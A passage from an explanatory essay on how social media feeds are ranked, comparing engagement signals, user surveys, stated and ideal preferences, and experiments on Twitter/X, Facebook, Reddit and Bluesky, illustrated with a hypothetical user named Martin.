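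| Housing explainer | 0.48 | 7.68 | 12.48 |

The explainer can now come first, but only if the survey weight is above 16.4, more than one and a half times the weight on replies. If the platform could predict Martin's answers better, giving 0.10 to the clip, 0.30 to the dog, 0.70 to the friend's post and 0.80 to the explainer, a weight just above 8 would be enough. A platform with weak predictions has to choose between a low survey weight, which changes the feed little, and a high one, which lets rough guesses dominate it.

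The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Participants said that people rarely chose anything but a 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and that "worth your time" was an easy standard to meet. YouTube once addressed this by making most of the answer options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry.

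Several platforms tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers agreed with their existing quality scores. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Agreement with an accepted measure is normally evidence that a question is valid, but it is much weaker evidence if the company picked the question because of that agreement, since it would have rejected any question on which users and raters disagreed.

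Some surveys change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer a "worth your time" survey, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms also said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, though other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether survey models are correlated with retention.

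### Value as a hidden variable

Someone has to decide how much a reply or a finished video reveals about what the user thought of a post, whether or not the platform uses surveys. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) proposed a way to estimate this from data. They worked at Twitter on notifications that recommend a tweet, and their method has four steps.

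1. Define a hidden variable, *V*, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. Nobody observes *V*.
2. Draw a diagram of what depends on what, known as a Bayesian network. Arrows run from *V* to almost every behaviour, because people are likely to act differently towards things they value. Arrows also run from opening a notification to replying, because nobody can reply to a tweet without opening it.
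3. Choose one behaviour as an anchor, meaning a signal whose relation to *V* the researchers are willing to assume. They chose the button "See less often" and assumed that nobody who values a notification ever clicks it.
4. Count how often the anchor occurs together with each of the other behaviours, and solve for *V*.

Under the assumption in step 3, the calculation comes down to

P(valued | behaviour) = 1 − P("See less often" | behaviour) / *s*

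Here *s* is the rate at which people click "See less often" on notifications they don't value, among those who have seen, opened or clicked on them in the same way. Suppose *s* is 2% for people who click through to a tweet. If 0.2% of those who also reply ask to see less, then 10% of repliers didn't value the tweet, and the probability that a replier valued it is 0.9. If 0.8% of those who watch the video ask to see less, then 40% of viewers didn't value the tweet, and the probability that a viewer valued it is 0.6.

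The anchor must meet three conditions. First, people who value an item must have a different chance of clicking the anchor from people who don't, whatever else they have done. Second, no other behaviour may depend on the anchor, which is plausible for a button that people usually press last. Third, a click on the anchor must be equally strong evidence that someone values the item, whether or not they opened the tweet first.

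Even then, *s* isn't observable, because it concerns people who don't value a notification. Milli and colleagues needed to know how often such people open or click on one anyway. They estimated this from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that nobody valued any of them. They also assumed that users valued half of the notifications the algorithm had chosen. They call this method a heuristic for getting a rough estimate. The estimate could be off if, for example, the algorithm had been trained to attract clicks, because people would then click more on its choices for reasons other than value.

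They fitted the model to three days of data on all such notifications. The starting probability that a user valued a notification was 0.5. A click raised it to 0.65, watching the video to 0.77, following a link to 0.84, a reply to 0.93 and lingering for more than 12 seconds to 0.95. The model also accounted for combinations of behaviors. If people entered the app by opening the notification and then stayed a long time, the probability was 0.91. If they were already in the app when they clicked on it, a long stay added nothing, and the probability was 0.64. A weighted sum like the one that ranks Martin's feed can't make this distinction, because it adds the same amount for a long stay in either case.

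These numbers depended heavily on the diagram. An earlier version had no arrow from opening or clicking to "See less often", and in it most behaviours lowered the probability of value, with a click bringing it down to 0.32. The researchers realised that people often look at a tweet before deciding they want fewer like it, so they added the arrows. The results then matched their expectation that every behaviour except opting out of notifications should raise the probability. The change was sensible, but because the researchers had used that expectation to judge whether the model was acceptable, the data didn't independently show that engagement is good evidence of value.

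The model's estimates depend on its anchor, the "See less often" button. Milli and colleagues open with the example of a user who replies to something because it made him angry, yet their model puts replies at 0.93. This can happen because an angry reply lowers the estimate only if the person also clicks "See less often", so people who enjoy a fight, or who never use such buttons, will look as though they valued the tweet. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few percent of users on most platforms use any ranking control other than following. The assumption can also fail the other way, if Martin values his friend's posts about her father but presses the button because he can't face them at work. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that some such assumption is unavoidable, and this method at least makes it explicit, so people can dispute it.

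They checked only whether the estimates had the expected pattern. They describe but did not run several other tests, including whether the estimates predict survey answers, whether people press the buttons for the assumed reasons, and whether ranking by the estimates reduces complaints.

The "value" in this model is the worth of one notification to one user. *V* is 1 whether someone opens a tweet about a charity out of concern for others or to look for a job there, so someone who knew *V* perfectly for every tweet still couldn't tell which personal value each tweet served.

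### What companies ask about harm

Companies also test ranking changes for harm, often by asking users. In a continuing survey, Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had come across bullying, nudity, misinformation or other problems in the past seven days. Such surveys can detect harms that automatic classifiers miss, such as a remark that looks harmless to an outsider but hurts because it comes from a former friend. The answers reflect each user's own judgment of what counts as bullying, although the company chooses which harms to ask about.

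Ranking changes can often shift reports of specific experiences, but effects on people's lives in general are much harder to find. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about changes that favoured "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being between them and users who had gone six months without the changes. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% but well-being didn't change. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect of ranking on broad measures such as well-being or polarisation at less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. That is less than two points on a common 100-point measure of hostility between parties. They caution that a null result doesn't show that the platforms are harmless, because experiments on individual feeds miss any effect that ranking has on what publishers produce.

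### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Outside researchers no longer need a platform's cooperation to test a different ranking. They can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders the feed before it appears on screen.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reranked participants' feeds on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study the following year as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had made broader changes, such as showing a chronological feed or fewer posts from like-minded sources, and had found no effect on polarisation. Piccardi's team instead targeted particular content. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including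 hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about one in ten posts in participants' feeds.

The team ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 participants, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other, with 529 participants, it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Both experiments lasted ten days, and feeds were left unchanged for the first three. The main outcome was a "feeling thermometer" on which participants rated supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

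In the first experiment, people shown fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. In the second, people shown more of them ended up 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Both intervals come close to zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone, but the two experiments had opposite effects, as predicted. When asked within the feed, people in the first experiment also reported 5 points less anger and nearly 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and people in the second reported similar increases. These differences in emotion had disappeared by the final survey. Calm and excitement didn't change at any point.

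The researchers found no significant difference in visits, time spent, posts, replies, likes or reshares. They had too few participants to rule out small changes, which could still affect a large platform's revenue.

The eight attitudes came from earlier research on threats to democracy, and the researchers set the threshold of four. Nobody asked participants whether they wanted to feel warmer towards the other party, and some may have thought it deserved their coldness. The emotion ratings are closer to the user's own standard because people reported how they felt, but someone who values justice may think anger is the right response to some news.

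### Three feeds on Bluesky

With a browser extension, researchers can only rearrange or add to what the platform has sent, but Bluesky lets outsiders build whole feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports an experiment on Bluesky, led by William Brady and published in *Nature* in 2026. His team randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first imitated the engagement ranking of the large platforms, the second was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

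The engagement feed showed people more political and morally outraged posts than the chronological one. The university puts the largest increases at about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Northwestern's business school, puts the increase for political posts alone at 57.3% after the election. People on the engagement feed also came to overestimate how much their network disliked the other party.

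They also misjudged how acceptable toxic posts were. According to Kellogg Insight, they thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it was, and Brady suggests that they had seen many users object to them. Northwestern University quotes Brady describing the opposite error, but also reports that the researchers hadn't expected the direction of the result, which fits Kellogg Insight's account better.

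The engagement feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. If Martin had been in the study, his behaviour probably wouldn't have shown that his impression of other people had changed. A platform that measured only engagement would miss this kind of harm.

Accuracy is an unusual standard for harm because it doesn't depend much on anyone's politics. The researchers can compare what people believe about their network with what the people in it say. They also found that after the election, people on the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. Enjoyment is the user's own judgement, although enjoying a platform is different from finding it worthwhile.

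It is less clear whose standard shaped the diversified feed. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the feed made no judgement about content and only evened out the influence of different users. But according to the university's description, it also lowers the chance of toxic posts and raises the chance of constructive ones, which requires someone to define "toxic" and "constructive". Bluesky's users lean left, so the results might differ on a platform with a more even political mix.

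A feed can also change opinions without making people more hostile. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Whether people consider that shift a harm depends largely on their own politics.

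### Five rankings on three platforms

The largest and longest of these experiments, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. Expert judges chose three of the rankings through a competition, and the researchers chose the other two. All five aimed to promote "prosocial" content, such as posts that might appeal across party lines. The sample was 9,386 people who used these sites on a desktop computer and kept the study's browser extension for at least a week. Of these, 2,729 saw the platforms' ordinary feeds.

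The researchers measured polarisation with an index that combined how warmly people felt towards each party's supporters and how comfortable they were having them as friends. A second index covered users' own experience, based on whether users reported that in the previous two weeks they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

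| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Swap in posts that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Swap in posts that both parties might like | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
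| Add news from reliable outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

SD stands for standard deviation, and an asterisk marks a difference from the control group that is significant at the 5% level. A negative number is an improvement for polarisation but a worsening for experience.

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. One component of it, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, though this change was significant only at the 10% level. General trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers found no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for it, or knowledge of the news. The ranking that added news to improve people's knowledge of it didn't measurably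 do so.

Users' experience got worse by 0.038 standard deviations. The evidence for this is stronger than for the fall in polarisation, because the estimate is about three standard errors from zero, while the estimate for polarisation is just over two. Adding news led to the largest estimated fall in polarisation and the largest estimated decline in experience. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news is often unpleasant and that people may not have welcomed posts from accounts they didn't follow. Only the ranking that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones significantly reduced polarisation without significantly worsening experience.

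The effects on time spent help show whether platforms' scores serve even the platforms' own goals. People in the study used X on their computers for about three minutes a day. Raising constructive posts and lowering toxic ones increased that time by about a sixth, so X's own ranking was evidently not maximizing these people's desktop use. Swapping in posts that both parties might like reduced it by about the same proportion. Neither change alone shows whether people were better off, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model demonstrates.

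The rankings also depended on measures that could fail. The team had planned to reward nuance, but dropped its nuance classifier after finding that it mostly responded to comment length. The ranking designed to find posts both parties might like used a language model to predict what an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, and the researchers didn't systematically check those predictions against real people. The lack of a clear effect on polarisation may mean that posts both parties like don't reduce it, or that the ranking didn't find them.

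Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but those who saw altered feeds dropped out at about the same rate as the control group. The extension also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that made the same changes everywhere might see larger effects. The researchers expect it would, partly because publishers would adapt to the new ranking.

The added news did some good by the researchers' standard but some harm by the users' own. The fall in polarisation is also open to interpretation. People seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither shift was significant alone. Someone who values open-mindedness might welcome both changes, while someone who values loyalty might regret the second. The surveys measured how people felt about each party, but did not measure how they wanted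 to feel.

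## What users say they want to see

In most of these experiments, researchers decided what counted as a better feed. A platform could leave more of that decision to its users by asking them which posts they want.

A stated preference is an answer to a question. Suppose the platform shows Martin each of his four posts and asks, "Do you want to see posts like this?" He says yes to his friend's post and the dog video, says no to the attack clip, and is indifferent to the housing explainer. If a yes counts as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, the friend's post and the dog video tie for first, the explainer comes third, and the clip, which the engagement score had put first, comes last.

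The two posts tie on Martin's answers, so the platform needs another rule to decide which he sees first. If it uses predicted engagement, the dog video ranks first, with a score of 1.75 against 1.30. With only three possible answers and hundreds of candidate posts, many posts would tie, and the tie-breaking rule would determine much of their order.

### Changing the question

Martin could answer all three of the questions below sincerely on the same evening.

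| Question | Attack clip | Friend's post | Housing explainer | Dog video | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want to see posts like this? (−1 to 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Friend and dog |
| How would you divide ten coins among these, by how much you want of each? | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Friend |
| Should everyone see more posts like this? (−1 to 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Explainer |

He can say yes to any number of posts but has only ten coins, so how he spends them shows which of two posts he wants more when he has said yes to both. When he thinks about everyone's feeds, he puts the explainer first because he believes the whole town should know about the housing plan, even though he found the post dull. Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which American adults said that platforms amplify divisive content but shouldn't. A person could give that answer out of concern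 for society and still enjoy an occasional divisive post.

The words "like this" are also ambiguous. Martin said yes to his friend's post about nursing her father, but he probably wants to hear from her rather than read more posts about sick parents. He may have said no to the clip because of the insults, the party or the subject. The platform has to guess what he meant, much as it had to guess why he clicked.

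Martin's answer also depends on when he is asked. Before he has seen the explainer, he may say that he wants more local politics, because he is judging the idea of it rather than a particular post, as he would be afterwards.

Pollsters ask about feeds in general. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% prefer the algorithm and 38% prefer chronological order. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which covered the poll, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. But people who already like what the algorithm picks may use social media more. Age could also explain part of the difference, since Sky TG24 reports that it is strongly linked to the preference for chronological order.

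People may favor a chronological feed in the poll because they like the idea of a feed that nobody has tampered with, or because they worry about missing something from a friend, even if they don't prefer the posts in it. To find out which posts people prefer, researchers have to show them posts from both feeds and ask.

### Twenty tweets from two feeds

Milli and colleagues did this in their audit of Twitter, published in 2025 and separate from Milli's earlier work on notifications. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. Participants installed a browser extension that covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. They could take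 part up to four times, and the study collected 1,730 usable responses in total.

For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answering no, indifferent or yes. They also rated the author's emotions and their own. If they considered a tweet political, they said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right.

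| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about own side | +0.08 |
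| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |

All these differences are statistically significant. They are measured in standard deviations of participants' average scores for their chronological feeds. If those averages follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.06 would move someone from the middle of the group past about 2% of the others, and a fall of 0.18 would move them back past about 7%. The much larger increase in anger expressed by authors would move them up past 18%.

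Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose, although they liked its political choices less than the political tweets in their chronological feeds. For the feed as a whole, this contradicts the criticism that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want. But the overall gain is tiny for an algorithm that considerably increased the time people spent on the platform in Twitter's own tests.

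Readers felt happier when the algorithm chose their tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and reduce the other three emotions, since platforms test for whether people come back. Among political tweets, those the algorithm chose expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological timeline.

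The researchers counted every non-political tweet as having no hostility, so the hostility score can rise because the feed contains more political tweets as well as because those tweets are more hostile. The audit also doesn't establish why participants wanted fewer of the algorithm's political tweets. Anger is a plausible reason, but another may be that the algorithm can pick tweets from accounts participants had never chosen to follow.

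The chronological feed that the researchers used for comparison reflects the algorithm's influence as well as users' deliberate choices, because people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey, and the platform has changed since 2023. Epstein and colleagues have since audited X against the values users say they hold, which is a different standard from whether they want to see particular posts.

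### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed that followed people's stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and kept the ten rated highest, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

Almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also became less partisan mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other side. Tweets in this feed and in the algorithm's feed showed no significant difference in how they made readers feel about either side.

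The researchers then broke ties by hostility instead of at random, putting the less hostile of two equally rated tweets first. Hostile content fell sharply, and readers' exposure to tweets from their own side no longer rose. Both versions match participants' ratings equally well, because tie-breaking affects only the order of tweets with the same rating. A platform could therefore follow its users' stated preferences exactly and still have to decide how much hostility to show them.

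The small pool limits what the simulation can show about a real platform. The algorithm had chosen about half of the tweets for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side for participants to say yes to. A platform could search thousands of candidates for such tweets, but it would have to predict most users' ratings, whereas the simulation used ratings participants had already given.

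### Friends' posts on Facebook

An earlier study points in the opposite direction. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, asked whether algorithms pick up biases from quick choices that people wouldn't show if they took their time. This is the Facebook audit that Morewedge and colleagues cite. In its model,

chance of a click = 1/(1 + exp(−*u*(1 − *b*)))

where *u* is how much a post is worth to the user. For posts by people in the user's own group, *b* is zero. For posts by outsiders it is a penalty, which grows when people choose quickly. A post worth 1 from the user's own group has a 73% chance of a click. With *b* at 0.5, an equally good post from an outsider has a 62% chance, less than the 65% for an own-group post worth only 0.6. An algorithm that ranked by clicks would put the worse post first.

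Agan and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory task in which 981 people chose films recommended by strangers, whose names the researchers had randomly assigned to signal race and gender. Participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. Those with plenty of time were 1.4 points more likely, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, neither hurried nor unhurried participants showed a significant preference for their own group. The evidence that haste biases people's own choices is therefore mixed, but in both experiments recommenders trained on the hurried choices more strongly favoured films recommended by the participant's own group.

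For the Facebook audit, 662 American users shared their screens with an interviewer over Zoom. The interviewer recorded the order of the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed and the apparent race of each poster. Participants rated those people's posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to"). Posts with higher ratings tended to rank higher in the feed. But when two posts had similar ratings, the one by someone of the participant's own race tended to rank higher. Own-race posts in the lowest quarter of ratings ranked nearly as high as posts by people of other races in the second-lowest quarter.

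The same pattern appeared in India between Hindus and Muslims. If Facebook had ranked by the ratings alone, people would have seen more from friends outside their own group. On Twitter, ranking by ratings reduced how much people saw from the other political side.

Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly deliberate, while racial and religious favouritism may be more automatic. If so, giving people time to reflect would weaken racial and religious favouritism but not political favouritism. The two studies also define an outsider differently. In the Facebook study, the outsider is a friend, whose post may have nothing to do with race. The Twitter study goes by the political leaning of the tweet, which may be an attack on the reader.

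Another possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that people behave differently towards the two kinds of outsider. Someone scrolling quickly may pass over a post from a friend of another race without noticing, but stop to write an angry reply to a tweet from the other party. Engagement would then understate their interest in the friend's post and overstate their interest in the tweet. Switching to stated preferences would correct both errors by ranking the friend's post higher and the tweet lower.

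Social pressure could also contribute. Many Americans would be ashamed to admit that they prefer posts by people of their own race, but few would be ashamed to admit the same about their own party. The Facebook participants also gave their ratings while an interviewer watched. As a precaution, Agan and colleagues didn't tell participants that the study was about race, and when they asked 50 people to guess its purpose, none mentioned race or group bias.

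They also argue that if people had distorted their answers, the effect should have appeared in Facebook's friend suggestions too, where they found no bias. That argument is weaker than it looks, because for friend suggestions they asked how familiar each person was, not how much participants wanted to connect, and people have little reason to distort an answer about familiarity.

### Choosing a whole feed

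In both studies, people rated posts one at a time. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia instead had young Americans put together a whole feed. In an initial survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They also divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much of each they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

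That contrast is weak evidence of how common such a gap is. The researchers wanted to learn how people explain the gap, so they dropped the four people who didn't show one, and their results cover only the 20 who then completed a usable interview. They counted a gap when someone reacted to low-quality news but gave that kind of post at most one coin. A single reaction during a hurried minute is also weak evidence of what someone wants.

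In the interviews, participants arranged a feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. They put more trustworthy sources near the top and mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content.

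Ratings of single posts can't measure a wish like that. A person may want to hear from the other side and still say no to each tweet from it, just as Martin may say yes to every dog video without wanting a feed of only dog videos. This could explain part of the difference from the Twitter audit, where users' answers about individual tweets added up to a more one-sided feed.

Kim and colleagues used invented readers to make participants less anxious about giving respectable answers, but this also changed what the study measured. A participant who chose balanced news for an undecided teenager didn't necessarily want it for themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that participants might think differently about their own feeds. The researchers also included a range of political views in the 15 posts, which made a balanced feed easy to put together.

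Four participants ended up with something close to an engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would about how to hold people's attention. The other two had thought about what they wanted and sincerely asked for an educational and trustworthy feed, but they didn't know the news sources well enough to recognise which posts belonged in one.

Braghieri (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose news sources for themselves. Some Facebook users were prompted to reconsider all the news pages they followed, using an interface that made changes easy. They made large changes even without new information about the outlets, and such information had no effect on its own. Their new sets of pages were less slanted, more reliable and closer to what they had said they wanted. Although following a page is a deliberate act, these users had evidently let old choices stand. The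 result also suggests that people's stated preferences needn't favour their own side when they choose a set of sources for themselves.

### Hurried answers and missing ones

A survey doesn't guarantee reflection, though researchers often treat stated preferences as more reflective than clicks. In the Twitter audit, participants answered at least ten questions about each of nearly twenty tweets, and more about political ones. That is close to 200 answers in about half an hour, or roughly nine seconds each. Someone who has just rated a tweet's anger on a five-point scale may also judge the tweet differently from someone who comes across it while scrolling.

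Milli and colleagues can't rule out that participants got tired during the survey. They inserted two tweets with an obvious political leaning as an attention check and excluded the roughly 15% of completed surveys that failed it. Because tweets from both feeds appeared in random order, tiredness should have affected both about equally. It would make the difference between them harder to detect more than it would favour one. The comparison between feeds is therefore more reliable than any single rating, but a platform ranking Martin's posts would depend on single ratings.

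A recommender that relied on stated preferences would have very few of them to use. Even the most diligent participants in the Twitter audit rated fewer than a hundred tweets. The people who answer may also differ from other users. The audit required participants to install an extension that read their feeds, and nearly a fifth of those who agreed to take part didn't complete that step, because they decided against it or the software failed.

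Small differences in wording also make the ratings harder to compare. Before asking for ratings, Agan and colleagues reminded people that there were more posts than Facebook could show them, which invites people to compare each post with others that could take its place. Milli and colleagues gave no such reminder, so a participant could say yes to everything. A rating of 4 out of 7 on Facebook may or may not reflect the same attitude as "indifferent" on Twitter, and nobody has asked the same people both questions about the same posts.

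### From an answer to a value

Even if a platform had a careful, honest answer from every user about every post, what people say they want might not be what they value. The Twitter feed built from stated preferences is a good test of whether the two match, because its lean towards the reader's own side came directly from participants' answers.

Four people could have given those answers for different reasons. One is loyal to her own side. Another cares about honesty and thinks the other side's tweets are false. A third is tired of abuse. The fourth values open-mindedness and would like to read a thoughtful opponent, but found only insults among her twenty tweets. Their ratings would be identical, even though loyalty and open-mindedness are nearly opposite values here.

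The audit provides some evidence against the explanation that participants mainly disliked abuse. If they had, they would also have rejected attacks on the other side, but those remained about as common as in the algorithm's feed. This finding is about the group, so it doesn't identify any particular person's reasons.

The inference can also fail in the other direction. Martin gave the housing explainer a 0 because he was indifferent to it, but he may still care a great deal about whether his neighbours can afford their homes. He may have found the post badly written, or already known everything in it. In either case, a platform that took his 0 as a measure of his concern would misjudge how much he cares.

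The reasons behind a user's ratings matter when a platform ranks new posts. For posts she has already rated, there is a strong case for respecting her answer and showing her fewer posts like the ones she rejected, rather than speculating about her character. But suppose the next candidate is a courteous, well-argued tweet from a politician on the other side. The loyal user would rather not see it, while the open-minded one has been hoping for something like it, and the platform can't tell the two apart from their past ratings.

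## What users would want on reflection

People have views about their own wants, and a rating of a post doesn't record those views. For example, Martin likes dog videos and is happy that he does. Political fights online also hold his attention, but he wishes they didn't.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to watch a clip. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wishing one didn't want to watch such clips. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and also wants not to crave it. When he takes the drug, he acts on his strongest desire but feels that he is acting against his will.

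Another of Frankfurt's examples is a doctor who treats addicts. He would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but he doesn't want to take the drug. Wanting to have a desire is therefore weaker than wanting to act on it. Martin might like to be curious about planning law without wanting to spend this evening on it. A platform that asks about his ideals should distinguish between the two.

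### Martin's ideal ratings

Martin's ideal preferences are what he would like to want. Suppose the platform asks him to rate, from 0 to 100, how much he would ideally want to read or watch each of his four posts.

| Post | Engagement score | "Do you want to see posts like this?" | Ideal rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing explainer | 0.48 | 0 | 85 |
| Friend's post | 1.30 | 1 | 60 |
| Dog video | 1.75 | 1 | 40 |
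| Attack clip | 2.25 | −1 | 10 |

Ranking the items by their ideal ratings exactly reverses the engagement order. The explainer now comes first, though no set of positive weights on likes, replies and full watches could rank it above third.

Martin was honest when he said he was indifferent to posts like the explainer, but he would still like to be the kind of resident who reads about a housing plan before the council votes on it. An ideal preference is a user's judgement of the wants they report in ordinary stated preferences. The two can agree, as they would for someone who loves long articles and is glad to love them.

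An ideal preference is also narrower than a value. Martin's 85 applies only to the explainer and doesn't show why he chose that number. He may have chosen it because he cares about neighbours who can't afford their rent, which would also be a reason to show him an appeal from a food bank, or because he would like to sound well informed at work, which would be a reason to show him a summary of business news.

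The philosopher Gary Watson thought this reason was what mattered. In *Free Agency* (1975), he objected to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is just another desire, with no special authority over the others. For Watson, authority comes from what a person values. Martin's wish to want the explainer would then count only if he thinks following the housing plan is worthwhile.

### One article, chosen in two ways

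*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a recommender targets users' ideal preferences. In an initial training study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, they rated how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now and how likely they were to save it for later.

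The researchers set aside ten articles, chosen for the size of the gaps between the two ratings. For each article, they trained one model to predict the actual rating and another to predict the ideal rating. The models used only a person's read-now and save-for-later answers on the other 42 articles. Their predictions were off by about 25 points out of 100 on average. The article with the highest predicted rating was among the person's real top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

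In the main experiment, 6,488 new people gave read-now and save-for-later answers for the same 42 articles. Each then received one recommendation from the set of ten, either the article they would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or a random one. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than the random one on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the two personalised groups for whom the two methods would have picked different articles.

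| Outcome (seven-point scale unless noted) | Aimed at actual preference | Aimed at ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
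| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences are statistically significant. If the two groups were about equal in size, the test statistics imply that ideal targeting raised "better off" ratings by about 0.37 standard deviations and lowered enjoyment by about 0.26. Willingness to use the service again rose by only about 0.09, a small gain for a company that loses nearly a quarter of its clicks. The payment figures are weaker evidence because nobody had to pay, and almost half the people in a pilot study had said they would pay nothing.

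The ideal models were more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, while the actual models were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People may well have enjoyed the scandal story more but felt better off for reading the finance tips.

A "click" in this experiment meant choosing the recommended article over a random one from the ten, since participants had to read something. With ideal targeting, 60% chose the random article. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, so the researchers could also ask reluctant readers, those who hadn't chosen it, what they thought of it. The gains from ideal targeting didn't differ significantly between reluctant and willing readers. Reluctant readers in the ideal group were also more inclined to read similar articles in future than those in the actual group, by 0.27 points, while willing readers showed no such difference.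 People may come to want what they would have skipped, though the researchers hadn't predicted this result, and the evidence that reluctant and willing readers differed in this way was only borderline.

Each person read a single article, so the experiment can't show how people would feel after a month of finance tips. "Better off" is also a self-report, given just after reading, and nobody checked whether the readers went on to manage their money better. Someone who believes that a responsible adult reads about pensions will probably give such an article a high ideal rating, and the same belief could lead her to say that it made her better off. The link between the two answers may therefore partly reflect such beliefs rather than any benefit from the article.

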